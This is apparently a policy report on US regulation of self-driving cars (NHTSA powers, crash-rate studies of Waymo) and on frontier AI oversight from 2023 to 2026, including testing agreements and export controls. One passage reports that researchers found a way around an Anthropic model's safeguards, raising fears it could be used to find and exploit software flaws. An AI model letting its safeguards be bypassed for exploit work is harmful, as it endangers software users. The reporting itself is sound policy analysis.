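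NHTSA could meet this requirement by testing a few defined situations on a track. It would have more difficulty with a rule requiring companies to write a convincing safety case, because reviewers could disagree about what is convincing. If Congress wants safety cases, it would help to say so in a statute, as the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would.

A later administration could not simply drop the standard. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by repealing a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts without properly considering the alternatives. *Loper Bright* left that precedent intact.

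### The lawsuits that companies and unions did bring

Carmakers did sue over a binding standard for automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a crash is imminent. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and estimated it would save at least 362 lives a year. By September 2029, most new cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation filed its *Petition for Review* (2025) with the appeals court on January 17, 2025, 52 days after NHTSA published a revised version of the standard and a week before the filing deadline.

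Congress had ordered NHTSA to write this standard, so the agency's basic authority was not in doubt. But the case never reached a decision. In February 2025 the Department of Transportation asked the court to pause it while the new administration reviewed the rule, and nobody objected (Harris, Cheatum and Brown 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline back two years, to September 2031, so carmakers may get the extra time without winning in court. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

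Aurora's case followed a similar course. The self-driving truck company asked the Department's trucking regulator for relief from the rules on warning devices around stopped trucks. The regulator refused under the Biden administration, and Aurora sued. Aurora dropped the case in October 2025, and in January 2026 the regulator granted a temporary waiver, according to Covington. No court decided how much freedom the regulator had to refuse. The sequence suggests the change of administration helped Aurora more than the suit did, although the suit may have given officials a reason to act.

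Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reported that Teamsters California sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in August over its new regulations. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the union also named other state agencies and alleged that the department had not properly analyzed the economic and human costs of driverless trucks. *Loper Bright* does not govern the case because the federal APA applies only to federal agencies. But the suit shows that state permit systems also carry legal risks, and that workers may sue when an agency allows driverless vehicles.

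All three plaintiffs had strong reasons to sue. The carmakers faced an expensive engineering requirement, Aurora could not easily run trucks with nobody aboard, and the Teamsters stood to lose jobs. A crash-reporting form gives companies less reason to sue.

### Two rulings from other fields

On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality order, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The Commission could impose these rules only by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. It had adopted that classification in 2015, dropped it in 2018 and restored it in 2024. Another appeals court had largely upheld both the 2015 adoption and the 2018 reversal under *Chevron*. The Sixth Circuit read the statute for itself and concluded that broadband was an "information service",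 which the Commission could not regulate in this way.

NHTSA's standing order would pass this test more easily. It does not depend on one disputed classification, because the agency can demand reports from "any person". The order's legal basis also has not changed from one president to the next. The ruling is more of a warning for future attempts to gain sweeping new powers by redefining an old term.

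The second ruling came on March 31, 2025, from a federal district court in Texas. The Food and Drug Administration had issued a rule regulating laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, as medical devices. It had long claimed this power but had generally chosen not to use it. The judge held that the tests were professional services rather than devices and noted that Congress had passed a separate law for laboratories. The agency withdrew its rule that September.

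This case is closer to self-driving cars, because a robotaxi company could argue that it provides a driving service and that states, not NHTSA, regulate drivers. The argument is weak for software installed in a car, since the Safety Act's definition of equipment includes any "system", but it is stronger for the people and offices that support the car. If NHTSA wrote a safety standard on the training of remote assistants, it would have to explain how a worker in a control room is part of a vehicle's performance. NHTSA avoided that question with Zoox by making trained assistants a condition of the exemption.

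### Weaker agencies, or more government by order

*Loper Bright* could weaken regulation by agency order because NHTSA relies on a 60-year-old statute, the Safety Act. Whenever the agency applies the Act to something new, a company now has a better chance of persuading a judge that Congress meant something narrower. A ruling against NHTSA could also fix the statute's meaning until Congress changed it, so officials may settle for less in negotiations than they once would have. Nor would courts defer to NHTSA if it stretched a standard to let cars without pedals comply.

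The opposite view is that the decision gives officials who want some influence over driverless cars this year more reason to use orders, guidance and exemptions instead of binding standards. A binding standard invites a lawsuit within 59 days, as the emergency-braking rule shows. Guidance rarely reaches court, and companies seldom sue over exemption terms they negotiated themselves.

The timing doesn't support a strong version of either claim. NHTSA chose guidance in 2016 and the standing order in 2021, when it could still rely on *Chevron*. Since June 2024 it has narrowed the order and introduced Operational Authorizations, but it has also used ordinary rulemaking to remove old requirements. Deregulation and the slowness of rulemaking explain those choices at least as well as fear of the courts.

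*Loper Bright* probably does more to preserve NHTSA's current mix of regulatory instruments than to change it. The instruments NHTSA relies on most either have explicit statutory support or create no duties, so they lose little without judicial deference. Companies would have most reason to challenge a binding test of how well a car drives, which NHTSA has not yet used. That gives a cautious agency another argument for delaying such a test, even though the statute supports it.

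The table lists the instruments from least to most exposed. The last row is hypothetical and shows roughly where the Safety Act's reach ends.

| Instrument | Main legal support | Best argument against it | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Creates no duty for a court to review | NHTSA is enforcing it as if it were law | Very low |
| Standing order | Express power to require reports by "general or special order" | It is really a rule, and NHTSA took no comments first | Low |
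| Part 555 exemption | Terms the agency "considers appropriate" | NHTSA judged overall safety without establishing how well the car drives | Low to moderate |
| Software recall | Equipment includes any "system" | NHTSA has not proved a safety defect in the current software | Low on authority, moderate on proof |
| Driving competence standard | Duty to prescribe safety standards | The test is not objective or practicable | Moderate, and higher for a safety-case rule |
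| Interim rule on cars already built | No limit in the statute on when a company built the car | NHTSA had no good cause to skip comments | Moderate to high until a final rule |
| Federal approval before any driverless car operates | None that is explicit | Major questions doctrine, and a statute based on self-certification | Very high |

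## Safety outcomes, and how far the rules can be credited

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage for researchers to calculate a meaningful crash rate. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, and outside researchers have reached similar results by other methods. There is much less evidence on deaths and on other companies, and little evidence that regulation is the reason for Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes.

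### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
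| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

That works out to 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo does especially well at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. Its advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes (88 against 169), probably because a robotaxi can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

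Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an earlier paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage by location and the report number of every crash it counts, so others can redo the calculation.

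### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It divides the number of crashed vehicles, not the number of crashes, by the miles driven, because a robotaxi fleet's rate is also measured per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing robotaxis with the first figure would make them look much worse than they are.

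The first of two adjustments gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have higher crash rates. The second raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 percent, down from 82 percent.

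Other biases are harder to remove. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages. None of its main cities gets much snow. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing robotaxis with that average is the right way to judge whether they reduce injuries today, but it does not show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

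### Outside checks

The most thorough independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies filed under NHTSA's standing order from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced the robotaxi figures rather than raising the human ones, by reading each company's account and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on its side. They found that a reasonable person would have called the police, or might have, in only 22 percent of the 736 crashes.

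Driverless Waymos were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. They had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin their rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it was based on two crashes in what Collision Repair Mag reported as about 555,000 miles.

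Estimates of Waymo's safety in San Francisco depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts its reduction in injury crashes there at 90 percent, while the IIHS figures imply 76 percent. The IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urbanized area, including quieter suburbs, and did not correct for injuries that human drivers never reported. The studies also cover different periods. Both estimates show far fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, but a precise percentage for one city is unreliable.

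Robotaxis are also often empty, which lowers their injury counts regardless of how well they drive. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Jang found that 28 percent of more serious crashes across all driverless fleets injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied robotaxis, the share rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain Waymo's air bag figures, since its air bags open whether or not anyone is aboard.

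The IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often per mile than human drivers, although the sample was small enough that the true rates could be equal. This result does not support the common suspicion that robotaxis brake oddly and cause other drivers to hit them. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, ADS vehicles hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often.

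These studies rely heavily on companies' own accounts of crashes. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts, and it identified the ADS vehicle as the one that hit the other in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed this. Its classifications tended to follow the company's framing, so Jang based the rear-end calculation on the recorded contact points instead.

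Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so the age of the human-driven cars does not explain the difference. Liability claims miss some poor driving, such as stopping unsafely, because the driver who hits a stopped car from behind usually gets the blame.

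### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

The US traffic death rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be expected to produce about 2.8 deaths, and slightly fewer fatal crashes because some crashes kill more than one person.

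With only about 2.8 deaths expected, luck matters a lot. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, the Poisson formula for rare events gives the chance of no deaths as e to the power of minus 2.8, or about 6 percent. Researchers usually want that chance below 5 percent, so even a record of no deaths would narrowly miss the threshold. Kalra and Paddock warned in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, that companies would need hundreds of millions of miles or more. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, their figure was 275 million miles without a death, based on a slightly higher death rate. At the 2026 rate, it would be about 294 million.

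The answer also depends on the benchmark. The table uses NHTSA's latest rate, the full-year rates from NHTSA (2026), and a local rate calculated from the IIHS data.

| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of none if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 2.8 | 6% |
| US deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 5% |
| US deaths, 2024 | 1.19 | 3.2 | 4% |
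| Drivers in fatal crashes, surface streets in Waymo's cities, 2021 to 2024 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 0.3% |

The local rate is a closer match because it leaves out freeways and counts vehicles the same way as Waymo's crash data. It is higher partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each driver. If six fatal crashes were expected, a record of none or one would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly, while two would fall just short of that.

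Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It combines them with serious-injury crashes, and its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If that count is complete, between zero and three were fatal, so the result for deaths could be either persuasive or inconclusive. The local rate also comes from roads that are faster on average than the ones Waymo uses, so it probably overstates how many deaths to expect.

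Proving a moderate improvement will take much longer. If Waymo's death rate were half the national rate, it would need to drive roughly two billion miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing the difference. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach two billion in the mid-2030s, although its fleet is growing. The software will have changed many times by then, so an average across all versions may not reflect the safety of the one on the road.

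### Danger without a collision

Like the standing order, crash rates leave out a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed work zone unless there is a collision. No crash database will link a patient's death to the robotaxi that delayed the ambulance. Waymo's analysis includes a crash caused by a stopped robotaxi only if the robotaxi was hit. It excludes crashes in which another vehicle swerves around a Waymo and hits something else, because police data on human drivers do not count untouched vehicles either.

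The comparison excludes the closed-lane incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways, for two reasons. They caused no reported collisions, and they happened on freeways, which the benchmark leaves out. The low injury rate is therefore compatible with California's finding of an imminent hazard, because a car can be very good at avoiding other traffic and still fail to recognize a lane closed by cones.

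Calculating a rate for these failures requires knowing both how often they happen and how often the cars encounter the situation. If a fleet illegally passes 20 stopped school buses, its failure rate is 20% if it encountered 100 of them but 0.02% if it encountered 100,000. California's new reports on cars stopped in traffic, combined with total mileage, will help regulators estimate how often the cars obstruct traffic. For school buses and work zones, regulators still mostly have counts of violations, with no comparable figure for human drivers.

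### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Cruise is the only other robotaxi company with a useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's crashes per mile in San Francisco with those of human-driven ride-hail cars. Waymo's crash rate was lower over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise's was significantly higher over about three-quarters of a million.

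The IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a supervisor aboard. It could not calculate crash rates because neither company released enough mileage data. Of Cruise's reported crashes, 35 percent were police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's, but these percentages don't measure how often each company's cars crashed.

Even identifying driverless crashes is difficult. When nobody was driving, Waymo entered "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching the 2021 to 2024 data for "none" would return 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. A claim about driverless cars based on that search would be almost entirely about Waymo.

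Tesla's Cybercab service began in September 2026, too late for any of these studies. Waymo's results cannot establish that the Cybercab is safe, since the two companies use different hardware, software and operating practices.

### Level 2 driver assistance

Waymo's figures don't measure the safety of Level 2 systems either. The main danger of those systems is automation complacency, which the NTSB had already found in Uber's Tempe crash.

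The NTSB (2026) reported on two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. On February 24, 2024, a Ford on an interstate in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Ford hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor BlueCruise braked or steered just before impact. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It identified the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as the driver's failure to respond due to alcohol impairment.

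The board also faulted Ford's system for monitoring drivers. The system failed to detect glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and could set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit, and no federal performance standard prevented either.

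In letters that April, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, more detailed crash recorders and a connection that automatically notifies the manufacturer of a reportable crash, which would help fill the gap in the standing order's Level 2 data. The board asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for Level 2 systems. According to a news story by Shepardson, Ford pointed out that one driver was drunk and promised to consider the recommendations seriously, and NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

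Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report this mileage, and in 2026 it closed the request as unacceptably handled and superseded. The new recommendations do not include mileage reporting.

### What the rules caused

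Waymo's low crash rate has several possible causes: its own caution and technology, fear of lawsuits, state permits, federal crash reporting, and its choice of easy roads. These all operated at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

Easy roads probably explain some of the IIHS result. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was unknown for many of the human crashes. Waymo's weighting by area partly corrects for this, and San Francisco is not an easy place to drive. Waymo's expansion to freeways and snowy cities will be the best test. If its advantage shrinks sharply there, road selection mattered more than it now appears.

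The contrast between Waymo and Cruise is the strongest evidence that safety differed between companies. Both operated in San Francisco under the same permit system, liability law and federal reporting order, yet Waymo crashed less often than human drivers and Cruise more often. Their routes and hours differed somewhat, and the mileage was small. Even so, those rules did not guarantee a low crash rate.

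Another way to test the effect of state permits is to compare Waymo's safety record across states. If strict entry rules made its cars safer, they should have a better record in California than in states with looser rules.

| City | What Waymo needed to remove the driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | DMV and CPUC permits | 0.67 | 90% lower |
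| Los Angeles | DMV and CPUC permits | 0.86 | 65% lower |
| Phoenix | A written statement | 0.56 | 71% lower |
| Austin | No permit until 2026 | 0.52 | 84% lower |

California has both the largest and the smallest reduction, so the table shows no benefit from the state's permits. But comparing states could hide a benefit, because a software fix that California demands also reaches Waymo's cars in Phoenix and Austin.

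Permits have had a clearer effect on which companies stay on the road. California suspended Cruise, the operator with the worse record, in October 2023, which probably improved the average safety of the driverless cars still operating. That effect would not appear in a study of Waymo alone.

Liability is the hardest cause to isolate because every operator can be sued, which leaves no comparison group of companies free from the threat. Researchers could compare states with different limits on damages, or study how a fleet changes after a large verdict, but companies would have to release far more data on their operations. Cruise faced the same kind of lawsuits as Waymo, so liability alone did not make companies cautious.

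The effect of federal reporting on how the cars drive is also unknown. NHTSA narrowed its order in June 2025 but kept the duty to report serious crashes, so researchers could compare serious-crash rates per mile before and after, though any change would be hard to separate from the effects of software updates. It is much easier to show that the order has added to public knowledge, since Waymo's analysis, the IIHS study and Jang's study all depend on the reports it requires. Without the order, the public would largely have to take companies' word for their crash records.

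Texas began requiring state authorization in 2026, so researchers could compare the change in Waymo's crash rate in Austin with the change in Phoenix, where entry rules stayed the same. However, Waymo's figures imply only about 11 injury crashes in Austin through June 2026, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The comparison would work better if every operator reported monthly mileage by location, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough" to keep monitoring a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

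### The cost of delay

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes, including about 20 with a serious injury or a death, for every 100 million miles they drive in place of human drivers. In a statement reprinted in Shift into Safe News' *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. Waymo cites a RAND modeling study, which found that deploying a slightly better system early would prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

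The benefit depends on which miles the robotaxis replace. A passenger who would otherwise have walked or taken a train adds a car to the road, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel out its benefit, but the limit is much higher at its own crash rates. Its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Extra traffic therefore reduces the benefit but is unlikely to reverse it at Waymo's crash rate.

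When a company is less careful, delay can prevent harm, as it would have if it had kept Cruise's cars off the road until they improved. Deploying a weak system early can also slow the deployment of better ones. Uber's and Cruise's driverless programs each ended partly because of a single crash, and those crashes damaged public confidence in the technology.

Companies chose some of the delays that could be blamed on regulators. Waymo, for example, waited 20 months to open freeway rides to the public after California cleared them. Regulators most clearly delayed vehicles without manual controls, such as Zoox's, and service in cities that still require a driver, such as Washington. The case for regulators to move faster is strong when an operator has a long, independently checked record and the rule doesn't concern how the car drives itself, such as a requirement for a brake pedal. The case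 is much weaker for a new operator that does not publish its mileage.

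## 2023 to 2026: AI oversight without a federal statute

NHTSA could regulate self-driving cars without a new statute because the Safety Act already gave it power over vehicles, their equipment, and the companies that make them. No comparable federal law covers frontier AI models. Since 2023, two administrations have relied on voluntary promises, executive orders, and older statutes on defense production and exports. California and New York have passed laws requiring incident reporting.

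### Promises and a reporting demand, 2023 to January 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The commitments carried no penalties, and each company judged its own compliance, as with NHTSA's safety self-assessments.

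On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

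The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that helps the government secure supplies for national defense. Section 705 lets the president require reports from "any person", and anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. It is worded about as broadly as the power behind NHTSA's standing order on crashes, but the reports must serve the purpose of administering a law about defense production. A company could have argued that safety tests on a chatbot fell outside that purpose. The Defense Production Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them, whereas the Safety Act has no end date.

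Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting demand had lasted less than 15 months. NHTSA's standing order stayed in force through the same change of president, although the agency narrowed it three months later. Trump could end the AI reporting demand without repealing a statute, and a later president could revive it just as quickly if the Defense Production Act were still in force.

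### The federal testing agreements

The Biden administration also set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their major new models before and after release.

The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation, though Tom's Hardware reports that the center's main work barely changed. It still tests models for risks involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward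 safety* (2026). Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after the parties renegotiated them to reflect the administration's AI policy.

These agreements have outlasted the 2023 order, probably because companies are willing to cooperate in the ways they require. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. A company can decline to sign, and CAISI cannot stop the release of a model that does badly. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. One director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days.

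### Attempts to preempt state AI laws

Congress has come close to blocking state AI laws without putting a federal standard in their place. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but left it out.

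President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to restrict some broadband funding for states that had them. It also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

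The order did not cancel any state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes can preempt state law, and the Federal Communications Commission would have trouble finding such a statute after a court refused to let it regulate broadband as a telecommunications service. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested each federal preemption move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

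The Justice Department did intervene in one lawsuit, xAI's challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated decisions), according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). xAI also sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Neither case concerns the reporting of safety incidents.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's involvement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan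 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft's terms are better for states than those of the Senate's 2017 self-driving bill. That bill would have suspended state rules until NHTSA wrote standards, however long that took, while the AI freeze would end on a fixed date and come with outside audits. The AI proposal was still a draft in July. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to outlast the November midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

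### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

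The order calls for a voluntary framework for those models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, for early access. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, not before the public release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

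That part of the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Safety Act prevents NHTSA from approving cars in advance, so only Congress can change that limit, whereas the AI restriction is a presidential instruction that this president or the next can withdraw.

Safety advocates still welcomed the order as a change of direction. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS that a year earlier the White House had rejected AI safety as a concern. But the order covers much less than Biden's did. It addresses cyber capabilities, and a developer that doesn't participate faces no penalty.

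Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot judge whether a developer is following it, whereas anyone could read NHTSA's weak guidance and see which companies had ignored it.

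### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power that the order did not mention. Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

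Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and received its approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald, so voluntary testing had not protected the company.

The license requirement was prompted by a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The concern was that people could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Lutnick's department let named American organizations use Mythos 5 on June 26, then withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, ending what Cyber Security News (2026)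 called an 18-day standoff.

#### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military-intelligence service.

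Both grounds have problems. The government had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although under advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the department's website, remote access to software is not one. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

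Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The export statute shields decisions made under it from most ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, an obstacle that a challenge to NHTSA would not face. Legion could still argue that Commerce had gone beyond the statute altogether. Commerce withdrew the letter, which gave the court a reason not to decide the case.

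Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked in a June 18 letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Under a permit system, regulators normally answer such questions in advance, as California does in its published rules for self-driving cars.

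Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told lawmakers that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that CAISI handles such assessments, according to S&P Global. If CAISI handled this one, a center whose agreements are voluntary supplied evidence for a compulsory order, and other developers now have a reason to be careful about what they show it. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military uses of its models. The dispute does not prove that the letter was retaliation, but retaliation is hard to rule out when officials can use such a power privately against one company.

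#### Control without an order

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the June 26 letter as the beginning of a regime that gives the government control over frontier releases. This overstated the government's legal control, since the license requirement was gone four days later, but it described the government's bargaining power more accurately. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. According to Mayer Brown, the company did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. A request was enough because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

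### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

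Having an outside auditor is an improvement on the self-driving assessments of 2017, which nobody checked. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps. Critics also objected to the vague wording. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies internet policy, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

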